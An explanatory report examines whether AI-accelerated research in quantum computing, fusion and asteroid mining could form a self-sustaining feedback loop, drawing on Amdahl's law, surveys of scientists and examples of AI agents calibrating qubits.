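# AI-accelerated research in quantum computing, fusion and asteroid mining, and the question of a feedback loop

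## Three technologies and the claim about AI

Quantum computers would offer a new kind of computing, fusion plants a new source of electricity and asteroid mines a new source of raw materials. None of them does useful work on a commercial scale yet. Researchers in all three fields now use artificial intelligence (AI) to choose and run quantum experiments, control the hot gas inside fusion machines and help spacecraft navigate. AI in turn requires computer chips, electricity and metals. Some people therefore expect a cycle in which AI speeds up research on these technologies and the technologies then make AI better, cheaper or more plentiful. How strong this cycle could be depends largely on what the technologies are and how far they have developed.

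### Quantum computing

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A full description of n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes, so 50 qubits need about a million billion of them. But a measurement gives back only a single string of 0s and 1s, so the machine can't simply try every answer at once and report the best one. *Quantum Computing* (2026) explains that the advantage comes from interference, in which amplitudes can cancel as well as add. A good algorithm makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up. Only some problems have a structure that allows this. The best known are simulating molecules and materials, and factoring large numbers. Much of today's encryption relies on factoring being hard.

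Qubits are fragile. Heat or a passing cosmic ray can disturb them, and even good machines get roughly one in a thousand of their two-qubit operations wrong. The physicist John Preskill described the resulting gap in a December 2025 talk, Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century*: today's machines can carry out thousands of two-qubit operations, while most scientific and commercial uses need billions or trillions. The proposed remedy is error correction, which spreads the information of one "logical" qubit over many physical ones and checks them again and again for signs of trouble. Extra qubits bring extra protection, but they also bring extra places for something to go wrong. Redundancy therefore pays only when the physical error rate p is below a threshold t. Below it, the logical error rate L falls according to

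L ∝ (p/t)^((d+1)/2)

where d, the code distance, measures the amount of redundancy. Each increase of d by two divides the error rate by t/p.

Experiments now show error rates falling as more physical qubits are used for each logical qubit. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) used Helios, a Quantinuum computer whose qubits are electrically charged atoms. They saw about 550 errors per million rounds of error checking with 13 physical qubits per logical qubit, about 38 with 37 qubits, and about 5 with 73 qubits, a roughly twelvefold improvement per step. The last figure is rough because it rests on three failures in 29,000 runs. It also covers only stored information, and a useful computer has to operate on that information too.

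Until recently the leading machines were hard to compare because each company favoured its own measures. In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on several of these machines. A machine's score is the number of standard operations in the largest random circuit (a sequence of operations on qubits) that it completes with acceptably few errors.

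| Machine | Maker | Qubits | Largest successful circuit | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willow | Google | 105, superconducting | 216 operations | 20 million |
| Boston | IBM | 156, superconducting | 204 operations | 310,000 |
| Helios | Quantinuum | 98, trapped ions | 1,504 operations | 303 |

Some of the authors work at Quantinuum, whose machine has the highest score, though it was also by far the slowest of the three in the same test. More importantly, a useful task would need a far higher score. Factoring a 2,048-bit number, a common size for encryption keys, would take a machine with a score of about 250 million, so circuit size has to grow around 100,000-fold. At the pace since 2018, that would take until between 2050 and 2070, and Proctor and colleagues expect growth without error correction to flatten before then. Error correction is the way around this limit, but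 it is at an early stage. When they ran the test on error-corrected qubits in Helios, the largest successful circuit shrank to 40 operations. Other designs may catch up. Machines that hold uncharged atoms in laser light have grown quickly, and *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026) records the stable trapping of about 11,000 atoms in 2026, although computing with atoms is much harder than trapping them.

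Companies have repeatedly announced a "quantum advantage", meaning a computation that no ordinary computer can match, and ordinary computers have caught up several times. In 2019 a 53-qubit machine finished in 200 seconds a task that its builders thought would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. Better classical methods later cut that to minutes. On 30 July 2026 IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* presented three new papers. Outside researchers soon worked out the exact output probabilities for the main circuit in one of them, and the experimenters posted a harder circuit. By November Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, had reproduced the harder circuit too, using eight graphics processors of the kind used for AI. The classical run took 864 seconds, compared with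 870 for the quantum machine, and its results were much closer to the ideal ones. This work did not address the other two papers, which concern different tasks.

### Fusion power

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the Sun. Most projects use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel one another, so the fuel has to reach more than 100 million degrees, where it becomes a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. No solid wall can hold the plasma, so tokamaks and stellarators hold it in magnetic fields. A tokamak is a nearly symmetric ring, while a stellarator has a twisted shape that makes the plasma steadier but the machine harder to build. Laser fusion crushes a tiny fuel capsule so fast that the nuclei fuse before the fuel can fly apart.

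Physicists measure success by Q, the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy that goes into the fuel. Net energy gain means that Q is greater than 1, but Q leaves out the electricity the rest of the machine uses. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, put 2.05 megajoules of laser light into a capsule and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy out, but its lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. A power plant would need a far higher Q and would have to sustain it for years.

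As of August 2026, only one machine had achieved net fusion energy, according to Shankland (2026) in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*. Shankland writes for Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), an American company that wants its tokamak, SPARC, to be the next. CFS's chief executive said that month that SPARC was "about 80% complete", but outside experts remained divided over when fusion could become a commercial business, as Trabish (2026) reported in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) describes the $1 billion round as the largest for any fusion company since CFS's own in 2021. CFS had earlier said that SPARC would start up in 2027. ITER, a much larger international tokamak under construction in southern France, is due to start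 research operation in 2034 and introduce deuterium-tritium fuel in 2039, according to the schedule its managers set out in 2024.

### Asteroid mining

Asteroids are bodies of rock and metal that orbit the Sun, and some pass close to the Earth. A mining company would first have to find a suitable one, which is difficult because a telescope gives only a rough idea of what an asteroid contains. Reaching some near-Earth asteroids takes less fuel than landing on the Moon, though the trip can last years. Extraction is the least familiar step. Gravity on a small asteroid is so weak that a drill tends to push itself off the surface. Radio signals can take minutes to arrive, so the machinery has to run without a human operator much of the time. Water is worth most in space, where a processing plant could split it into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel. Platinum and similar metals might be valuable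 enough to bring back to Earth.

No one has mined an asteroid commercially, but space agencies have returned samples. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission delivered the largest, about 122 grams from the asteroid Bennu, in 2023 at a cost of about a billion dollars. The mission was scientific and was not designed for a low cost per gram, but it indicates how far current practice is from an industry.

### What "AI" means here

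The term "AI" covers several different kinds of program. In machine learning, programmers give the program examples instead of writing out the rules for a task, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The program takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and comes to favour the actions that increase the reward. A program that controls a fusion plasma, for instance, might be rewarded for keeping the plasma in the right shape. Manyika (2026), in *Introductory Notes*, traces the use of reinforcement learning in neural networks to 1951, when Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmunds built a machine that simulated a rat in a maze.

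Chatbots are built on language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text. An agent is a language model that plans a series of steps, uses tools such as code or laboratory instruments, and acts on the results. It can read the literature, propose an experiment and run it, but it can also go wrong in many more ways than a plasma controller, which does only one job, very fast. Success with plasma controllers is therefore weak evidence about agents, and vice versa.

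### The argument

The claim that AI and these technologies will drive each other forward has four premises:

1. AI speeds up research tasks.
2. Faster tasks speed up the whole field.
3. Progress in the field gives something back to AI.
4. The return is large and quick enough for the cycle to sustain itself.

People who argue for the conclusion often give evidence only for the first premise, which is the easiest to test. If an AI agent takes one hour to calibrate a qubit (to measure its properties and set the control signals so that it works as intended) and a physicist takes ten, the task speed-up is ten. The field speed-up, which is how many times faster the whole field reaches its goals because of AI, may be far smaller. Quantum engineers still have to make and cool the next chip, and a tokamak takes years to build however quickly engineers design it. A step that AI does not shorten is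 a bottleneck, and even a modest bottleneck can cancel most of the gain from a very large task speed-up.

Even if the field as a whole does move faster, AI benefits only if there is a return link, meaning a way for the field's progress to produce more, cheaper or better AI. Fusion plants might power data centres. Quantum computers might help design materials for chips, or perhaps take over some of the calculations inside AI itself. Asteroids might supply metals for hardware. All of these links are possible, but each can fail even if the technology succeeds. For example, cheap platinum would do little for AI developers who are mainly short of electricity. The premises therefore have to be tested separately for each field.

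If AI speeds up a field and the field's results improve AI, by however little, there is a feedback loop. This weak claim could be true of many fields without changing the world much, because a loop can fade. For example, if a 10% improvement in AI leads to discoveries that improve it by a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain levels off at about 20%. A self-sustaining loop keeps accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers, which requires that the gains do not shrink in this way from round to round. Even a strong loop might be hard to distinguish from ordinary industrial progress if each round is slow, for instance because it involves designing, licensing and building a power station.

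### From Good to the Genesis Mission

The idea of a self-sustaining loop goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

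Good's argument leaves out the factories, power and materials needed to turn a better design into a working machine. Good also says little about whether each improvement is harder to find than the one before. Quantum computing, fusion and asteroid mining enter the discussion as possible ways to supply the physical inputs he took for granted. The newer argument starts sooner than Good's, because its four premises can apply to programs that are good at only part of a scientist's work, while his explosion begins with a machine that outdoes people at everything.

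Scientists have grown used to a milder version of the idea. Manyika, who leads AI research teams and so is not a neutral observer, says that AI and science advance each other. One example of science advancing AI is John Hopfield's 1982 model of memory, which borrowed from the physics of magnets and helped lead to modern neural networks. Manyika also concedes that announcements of AI-made discoveries have included exaggerations, false claims and computer-simulated breakthroughs that did not work in practice.

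Governments have taken up the idea too. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed the order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), which instructs the US Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in a single AI platform. Agents on the platform are to test hypotheses and automate research work, and the department must review which of its laboratories have robots that AI could direct. The priority fields include fusion energy, quantum information science, critical materials and semiconductors, but not asteroid mining. The aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025).

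The order relies on the first two premises being true, and to some extent the third, since it also promises a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization". It does not claim that the process will become self-sustaining, and it still calls for more human researchers, through new fellowships, internships and apprenticeships.

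## Why speeding up tasks may not speed up a whole field

Some simple arithmetic shows how far a field speed-up can fall short of the task speed-ups behind it.

### Amdahl's law

The task speed-up, written s below, should compare work of the same quality, and the time with AI must include checking the output. If a program drafts an analysis in one minute and a scientist spends half an hour checking it, a task that used to take an hour goes about twice as fast, rather than sixty times as fast.

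It is harder to measure how much AI speeds up a whole field than a single task, because nobody can observe the same field both with and without AI. Any estimate depends partly on a guess about how the field would have developed otherwise.

Suppose a project takes a time T, and the steps that AI can help with take up a share p of it. Those steps last pT, and AI cuts them to pT/s. The other steps still last (1−p)T. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

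speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1−p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who in 1967 applied similar reasoning to computers with many processors. If half of a project is data analysis (p = 0.5) and AI does the analysis ten times faster (s = 10), the whole project goes 1/(0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8 times faster. Even if the analysis took no time at all, the project would go only 2 times faster, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. In general, the maximum speedup is 1/(1−p).

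| Share of the work that AI speeds up | s = 2 | s = 10 | s = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| p = 0.9 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| p = 0.99 | 1.98 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

An AI that is ten times faster at nine-tenths of the work is therefore far more useful than one that is a hundred times faster at half of it. For a field, p has to be a share of calendar time, not working hours. A chip that spends three months in a factory may take up very few of a physicist's working hours, but it still holds up the experiment for three months.

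### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's law describes a fixed list of steps that researchers carry out once each, in order. Real research differs from this, often in ways that help AI.

Many attempts fail, so the length of a project depends on the success rate as well as the speed of each attempt. Suppose a kind of experiment takes six months and works one time in ten. Researchers will need ten attempts on average, or five years. If AI helps them pick better candidates, so that one attempt in three works, the average falls to a year and a half. The project goes more than three times as fast, even though each experiment still takes six months. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a possible case. One of the AI company's models designed proteins to attach to chosen targets, and 35.1% of the designs succeeded, though the rate ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the target.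 Calculating a speed-up would also require the success rate of human designers on the same targets.

AI might also help researchers choose better projects. This benefit is hard to measure because it consists largely of avoiding bad projects. It may matter more as ideas become easier to generate. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes the resulting problem as one of selection, in which someone has to weigh how plausible each idea is, what a test would cost and how much the result would reduce uncertainty.

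A new method can remove a slow step. Biologists often needed months or years of laboratory work to find the shape of one protein, until Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold could predict it from the protein's chemical sequence. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, note that AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million structures, in some ways the equivalent of millions of researcher-years of experiments. In the formula, a method like this raises p as well as s.

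Amdahl's law can overestimate or underestimate the overall speedup when steps run in parallel. If a team writes control software while a factory spends two years making a magnet, faster programming doesn't bring the finishing date forward, so the law overestimates the speedup. But AI might also let a team prepare and analyse ten experiments at once instead of one after another, in which case the law underestimates it.

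### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for the research organisation Forethought, think AI will more likely than not produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Their argument is about the quantity of research effort, which grows by about 4% a year among humans. They estimate that the effort AI systems could supply is growing at least 25-fold a year, tenfold from more efficient models and 2.5-fold from additional computing hardware. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small part of the work, but once AI systems collectively match human researchers, the total would grow at roughly the AI rate.

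In their model, making progress ten times faster takes much more than ten times the effort. People working at the same time duplicate one another's work, and the easier discoveries tend to come first. A standard equation for this is

g ∝ S^λ / A^β

where g is the growth rate of technology, S is research effort and A is the level that technology has already reached. An exponent λ below 1 represents duplication, and a β above 0 represents the growing difficulty. If λ were 0.5, for instance, going ten times faster would take a hundred times the effort even before the problems got harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the requirement for a century in a decade at a 600-fold rise in effort over the ten years. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort rises about ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort. That scenario still assumes a thousandfold growth in the computing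 power available to run AI, which is itself a possible limit on AI research.

They accept that experiments will slow things down, and allow for this by raising the requirement to 10,000-fold. It isn't clear that this is the right kind of allowance. Extra thinking can make up for a large slowdown, but if Amdahl's law applies, the steps AI cannot shorten set a limit that no amount of thinking can overcome. For a field to move ten times faster, those steps must make up no more than a tenth of the original timeline, even if everything else happens instantly.

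MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the list of steps would change. With so much thinking available, researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing their experiments, reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and have robots run others in parallel. They also argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if particle physics made no progress. This seems a good answer for technology as a whole. It is less help to someone who needs a particular machine, such as a working fusion plant, because even a century of progress in mathematics would not provide one.

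Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, arrives at a similar pace for biology and pays more attention to what gets in the way. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic and so has a commercial interest in the answer. The essay imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei still expects five things to limit it:

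- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and hardware gets built at a certain pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and greater intelligence might not help much.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now.
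- **Human constraints.** These include laws, clinical trials and people's unwillingness to change their habits.
- **Physical laws.** Computation, for example, needs a certain minimum of energy for each bit it erases.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, though not around physical laws, and predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. The prediction is based partly on an estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and often long after the discoveries became possible. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Amodei infers that talent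 has been scarcer than experiments. That may be true of biology's tools, but quantum computers and fusion plants are large pieces of hardware, and Amodei lists hardware among the things limited by the speed of the outside world.

Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. These views are consistent because, although the average pace is similar, the longer period allows more rounds of experiment. If a goal takes four rounds, each lasting a year and depending on the last, it takes at least four years however many experiments run side by side. The length of a round varies greatly between fields. In a qubit laboratory it may depend on slow measurements, and in fusion on the years it takes to build a machine.

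### Ideas that get harder to find

The history of research gives some reason for caution. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) compared the progress of several technologies with the number of researchers working on them. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. According to Dubach's *The Physics Department That Slowed Down*, maintaining that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so effort had to grow by about 7% a year to keep progress steady. On that trend, doubling every researcher's productivity once would offset only about ten years of increasing difficulty.

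β in the equation above already represents this effect, which is a large part of why MacAskill and Moorhouse ask for a 600-fold increase, so the effect doesn't refute their argument. It is a stronger objection to the modest hope that a useful tool will set off a lasting acceleration by making scientists somewhat more productive.

The trend may also not continue. Bloom and colleagues could only measure what growing numbers of people achieved. Smith (2026), in *A golden age of science is coming*, argues that AI can do things human researchers cannot do even in groups. If so, the past record of human researchers may be a poor guide to future progress. This seems plausible for reading a whole literature or searching millions of designs, but it is harder to see how it would apply to making a magnet.

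### What has happened to scientists who use AI

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini model, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models and a survey of 637 scientists. The scientists reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week, and mostly put the time back into research. On a 40-hour week, that would mean doing 40 hours' work in about 33, a speed-up of about 1.2. The scientists estimated the hours themselves, and the figure doesn't measure discoveries. Many of the study's researchers work for Google, which sells AI. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, points out that the survey also recruited through online panels, so heavy users of AI may be over-represented.

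Checking AI's outputs takes up some of the time it saves. Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that, among people who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its outputs and 46% spend more than a quarter. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a protein and test it.

About 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. This is what one would expect if AI speeds up only the early stages. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a year will still test ten if its scientists start to produce thirty, and the other twenty will be added to the backlog. Having more ideas to choose from should still help, because the best ten of thirty should be better than ten tested without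 any selection. But the survey can't show whether scientists choose well, and Codreanu and colleagues also found a tilt towards safer questions.

We can estimate p roughly. *How scientists use Claude* (2026) classifies about 207,000 research sessions with Anthropic's models and compares them with estimates of how scientists spend their research time. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, a Korean summary of the study, gives the shares of research time as 27.6% for data analysis, 16.0% for writing and communication, and 28.6% for gathering data. If AI did all the analysis, writing and communication instantly, p would be about 0.44 and research would go at most 1.8 times faster. The time shares are only approximate because they come from a catalogue of research tasks that economists built with the help of a language model.

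Anthropic also used an economic model to estimate how much scientific output could grow on an unchanged budget. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), widespread use of current AI would raise output 1.96-fold in computing and 1.41-fold in chemistry. If AI did everything except physical work, output would rise 15- to 16-fold in some computational fields but only three- to fourfold in laboratory sciences, where scientists spend about 40% of their time on physical tasks. Amdahl's law would cap the gain in those sciences at 1/0.4 = 2.5-fold. The model's figure is higher, presumably because it allows scientists to replace some expensive laboratory work with cheap thinking. These estimates are scenarios that largely leave out the cost of equipment and materials, and nobody has observed gains of this size.

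Opinion surveys add little here. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of scientists who use OpenAI's ChatGPT, reports that 98% of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the researchers asked 250 people to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI. The answers are forecasts by people who had already chosen to use ChatGPT.

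*Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a randomised trial, which comes closer to measuring an effect. The researchers recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, picked at random, two months of access to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming and data work. They then followed both this group and a control group for six months. The scientists with access were more likely than the control group to use AI for data cleaning (34% against 25%) and for checking whether their results held up under different assumptions (39% against 28%). They also started 14% more projects, but they had not submitted or posted more papers.

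Six months is short for social science, and some of the extra projects may still become papers. The trial also shows why randomisation matters. Scientists who chose to use coding agents produced more research than those who did not, and without a control group, readers might attribute the whole difference to AI.

### Self-driving laboratories

If experiments are the bottleneck, a natural response is to automate them. In a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out experiments and a program uses each result to choose the next one. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, collected published comparisons between such programs and simpler strategies, such as choosing experiments at random. They divided the number of experiments the simpler strategy needed to reach a given result by the number the program needed. The median ratio was six, so a search that would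 take 120 experiments with the simpler strategy would typically take 20 with the program. The advantage tended to grow with the number of variables in the search.

This saves work at the stage where scientists report a growing backlog, but it is still a task speed-up. It is measured in experiments rather than months, and it excludes the time needed to build the laboratory and decide what to look for. An experienced chemist would probably do better than random choice, so the advantage over human experts may be less than sixfold.

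Speed can also move the bottleneck to interpreting results. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, made 41 materials in 17 days, according to Dubach. Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the A-Lab's data and concluded that it had not discovered any new materials. They thought many of the products were probably known compounds that the automated analysis had misidentified.

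Automated laboratories don't yet offer a general way to raise p. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that they mostly handle certain chemistry experiments, that work with animals is much harder to automate, and that the laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

### More papers on fewer topics

Even if AI makes individual scientists more productive, the field gains less if they all work on the same things. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify AI-assisted research among 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. Yet the range of topics in AI-assisted research was 4.6% narrower, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

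It is unclear how much of the gap in papers and citations AI caused, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may simply adopt new tools sooner. Most of the papers also predate today's agents. A narrower range of topics need not be bad if scientists are focusing on problems where AI works well. But Hao and colleagues found that AI draws research towards topics with plentiful data, and this crowding would increase the duplication that λ represents in the growth equation. A field could then publish many more papers without reaching its goals much sooner.

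## How AI chooses and runs quantum-computing experiments

Laboratories that work with superconducting quantum chips are among the easiest to automate. Making a chip takes specialised machinery, and running it takes a refrigerator that cools it to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. But once the chip is cold, software controls almost the entire experiment, as Yankelevich, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Case Study* (2026). A program sends microwave pulses to the chip and records the signals that come back. Nobody has to pour liquids or move samples, so an AI system can run experiments without a robot. This makes superconducting qubits a favourable test of the claim that AI speeds up experiments.

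### Why qubits need constant measurement

A superconducting qubit is a tiny electrical circuit. Qubits built to the same design end up with slightly different frequencies, so each one needs its own control settings. Those settings go out of date as the qubits change. *Vibe Calibration* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median qubit's frequency on a processor in Beijing moved by 0.085 MHz in three days. That is about two parts in 100,000, but the error builds up as the qubit runs. A mismatch of 0.1 MHz puts a qubit half a turn out of step with its control signal after 5 microseconds. Other changes are sudden. For example, a microscopic defect in the chip can start to interact with a qubit, so that a measurement that worked one day fails the next.

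Calibration follows a standard order. The figures below come from one of the qubits that Yankelevich and colleagues measured at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

1. Find the resonator. A program can't read the qubit directly. It reads a neighbouring circuit, the resonator, which responds strongly at one frequency. The program sends in signals of gradually changing frequency and looks for a dip in what returns, which in this case was at 7.2928 GHz. The dip moves slightly (here by 0.17 MHz) when the qubit changes from 0 to 1, and this shift reveals the qubit's state. The program also has to find a suitable signal strength, because too strong a signal disturbs the qubit.
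2. Find the qubit's frequency. The program sends a second signal to the qubit and varies its frequency. When the signal matches the qubit's own frequency, 3.803 GHz here, it excites the qubit and the resonator shifts.
3. Set the pulse. A pulse at that frequency can turn a 0 into a 1, but only if it has the right strength and length. As the pulse gets stronger, the qubit swings from 0 to 1 and back again. The program fits a curve to these swings and picks the strength that takes the qubit exactly to 1.
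4. Measure how long the state lasts. The program sets the qubit to 1, waits and reads it. The average time before the qubit falls back to 0, known as T₁, was 32 microseconds. A second figure, T₂, describes how long a combination of 0 and 1 survives, and was 59 microseconds.

Each step uses the results of the ones before. If the program mistakes some other signal for the qubit's frequency in step 2, the later steps will fail or, worse, give plausible but wrong numbers. A single measurement takes from a few seconds to tens of minutes. Operations that link two qubits need further calibration, and a new kind of experiment on many qubits can take months and thousands of preliminary measurements to set up.

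### Choosing the next measurement

The simplest way to measure a qubit is to step through a fixed list of settings. A program can often get the same information faster by using the results so far to choose the most informative next measurement. A common criterion for this choice is expected information gain.

The program starts with a probability p(θ) for each possible value θ of the unknown property. Its uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities, in bits:

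H[p(θ)] = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ)

The entropy is 0 if the program is certain of the value and 1 if two values are equally likely. For each measurement x that it could make, the program lists the possible results y, works out how each result would change its probabilities, and averages the uncertainty that would remain:

expected information gain of x = H[p(θ)] − Σ p(y|x) H[p(θ|y,x)]

The sum is over the possible results y, where p(y|x) is the chance of getting y from measurement x, and p(θ|y,x) is the updated probability of θ after that result. The program makes the measurement with the largest gain, updates its probabilities and repeats the calculation. If some measurements take much longer than others, it can compare the gain per second instead.

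Suppose a physicist wants to know whether a control signal still matches its qubit. The detuning, which is the difference between the two frequencies, is either 0 or 0.1 MHz, with equal odds. The program applies a pulse that puts the qubit halfway between 0 and 1, waits for a time t, and then applies a second pulse that would undo the first if the frequencies matched. Without noise, the chance of reading 1 at the end is

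sin²(π × detuning × t)

with the detuning in MHz and t in microseconds. If the detuning is 0, the program always reads 0, whatever the waiting time.

After a wait of 5 microseconds, a detuned qubit gives sin²(π/2) = 1, so the program always reads 1. A single reading therefore shows whether the qubit is detuned, reducing the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.

After a wait of 1 microsecond, a detuned qubit gives a 1 9.5% of the time. Since the qubit has an even chance of being detuned, the overall chance of reading 1 is 4.8%, and a 1 would show that the qubit is detuned. The other 95.2% of the time, the program reads 0, and the probability that the qubit is detuned falls only from 50% to 47.5%, which leaves 0.998 bits of uncertainty. The expected information gain is therefore 1 − 0.952 × 0.998, or about 0.05 bit. Even twenty of these short measurements would miss a detuning 13% of the time.

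A longer wait isn't always better. After 10 microseconds, a detuned qubit has rotated full circle and always reads 0, just as a tuned one does, so the measurement gives no information. Real qubits also lose their state during the wait, and readings are sometimes wrong, so a real program would gain less than 1 bit from its best measurement and would have to repeat it.

The method can only choose among the possibilities it started with. Suppose the detuning is really 0.2 MHz, which is not on the list. After 5 microseconds the qubit reads 0, and the program assigns 100% probability to a detuning of 0, even though its calculation is correct.

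### Scripts, statistics and agents

Laboratories can automate calibration at three levels. A fixed script runs the same measurements in the same order and accepts any result that passes a preset test. It is fast and predictable, but Xu and colleagues point out that it can't determine why a step failed or what to try instead. Statistical methods like the one above choose each measurement based on earlier results, but only within a model written by people. An agent can read the laboratory's documents, look at a plot, judge whether the result makes physical sense, and go back several steps if it doesn't.

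A language model is more flexible than a script, but it takes seconds to answer instead of a fraction of a second, and it can make mistakes that a script could not. In practice, laboratories therefore use both. The agent decides what to measure and whether to accept the result, while ordinary software times the pulses, fits the curves and enforces safety limits.

An agent can also help write a better script. The American company QuEra builds neutral-atom quantum computers, which need lasers with an extremely steady frequency. InternetUA's *ШІ налаштовує лазери квантового комп’ютера в десятки разів швидше за людину* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes how QuEra and Anthropic let the Claude model experiment with a laser on a test bench. Four engineers had earlier spent three weeks on a recovery script that handled only the faults they had foreseen. The researchers now created faults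 on purpose, and Claude looked for ways to fix them, partly overnight. Engineers then turned the best strategy into an ordinary controller. The AI-developed approach restored the laser in 695 of 700 tests, usually in under six seconds, while a specialist needs five to ten minutes.

On those figures, the task speed-up is at least 50-fold for most faults. The result covers one subsystem on a test bench, and both companies have products to promote. But the quantum computer can keep the benefit without a language model, so the slowness of agents matters much less here.

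### Agents on real machines

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Oxford gave an early demonstration in *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework*, using three neighbouring qubits on a 16-qubit chip. They divided the work among several agents. One broke a written procedure into stages, others translated each stage into code, and others inspected the plots and reported whether the experiment had worked. The researchers first moved one qubit's settings away from their best values, and the agents restored them. In doing so, the agents judged that one measurement had captured too few oscillations to give a reliable frequency, and repeated it over a longer time.

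A harder task was to find settings for an operation that links two qubits. The agents had three hours and at most 100 experiments to find a suitable signal frequency and strength, and they succeeded using less than $5 worth of language-model time. The researchers had supplied rules of thumb for the search, such as making the signal stronger after a success and weaker after a failure, so the agents applied expert knowledge rather than discovering it. The agents then used the calibrated operations to entangle all three qubits, meaning their measurement results were linked in a way that ordinary bits cannot reproduce.

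In *Large Language Model-Assisted Superconducting Qubit Experiments*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2026) at the University of Chicago relied less on ready-made experiment code. Their system writes its own programs, using a library of documents about the laboratory's instruments and procedures. In one test, they asked it to find eight resonators but deliberately gave it a frequency range that contained only four. It found those four, and after a researcher told it to widen the range, it found all eight and measured how quickly each one loses energy. The run took about five minutes. Because the researcher stepped in, the test doesn't show whether the system would have looked for the missing four by itself.

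In a second test, the Chicago system reproduced a published experiment that measures how often reading a qubit knocks it out of both the 0 and the 1 state. This took about three minutes. Neither test's time includes preparing the instructions. For the second test, a chatbot first had to extract the method from the published article, and the system had to adapt it to the laboratory's equipment. Li and colleagues consider the dependence on written documents a significant limitation because it keeps the system from going beyond what people already know how to do.

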